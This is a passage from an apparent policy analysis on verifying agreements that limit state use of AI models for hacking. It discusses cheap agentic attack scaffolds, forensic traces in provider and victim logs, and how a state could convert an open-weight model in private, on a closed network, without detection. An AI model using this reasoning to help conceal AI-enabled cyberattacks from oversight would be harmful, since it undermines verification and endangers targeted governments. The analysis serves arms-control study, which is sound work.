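An agreement could instead require developers to remove attack material from training, as Moonshot did. If this removed so much skill that a state had to retrain the model to recover it, inspecting the weights would be more useful, because retraining would change them. A fall from 90.5% to 81% is probably too small to lead anyone to retrain the model.

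Watching for large training runs would not help, because a scaffold does not need one. Singer and colleagues spent at most $15 on model fees for an attack, and ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run with GPT-5. Running a very large model privately takes more equipment (Kimi K3's weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast), but many companies and universities have suitable servers.

The cases left other traces in the providers' records, on servers that operators had left open, and in the victims' logs. Some of these traces are more useful than others for telling a military operation from a civilian one. A copy of the scaffold proves little, because penetration testers use the same software. The code for Incalmo and ARTEMIS, for example, was published so that defenders could use it. A scaffold is much better evidence when it is found with a list of foreign ministries and a folder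 of their documents. Orders, contracts and payroll records would be better still, because they could show who the operators worked for, but investigators have not published any for these cases.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from operations that had already begun, and some of it exists only because the operators were careless. An agreement could ban the use of civilian models for state hacking and rely on such evidence to expose violations afterwards. A ban on conversion would be much harder to enforce, because a state could prepare in private. It could download an open-weight model, connect it to a scaffold on a closed network and practise on a replica of another government's systems. No provider would receive the requests, no victim would have logs, and the weights would match the public download. Inspectors would have to enter the building and see the practice network, the scaffold's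 records and the people using them.
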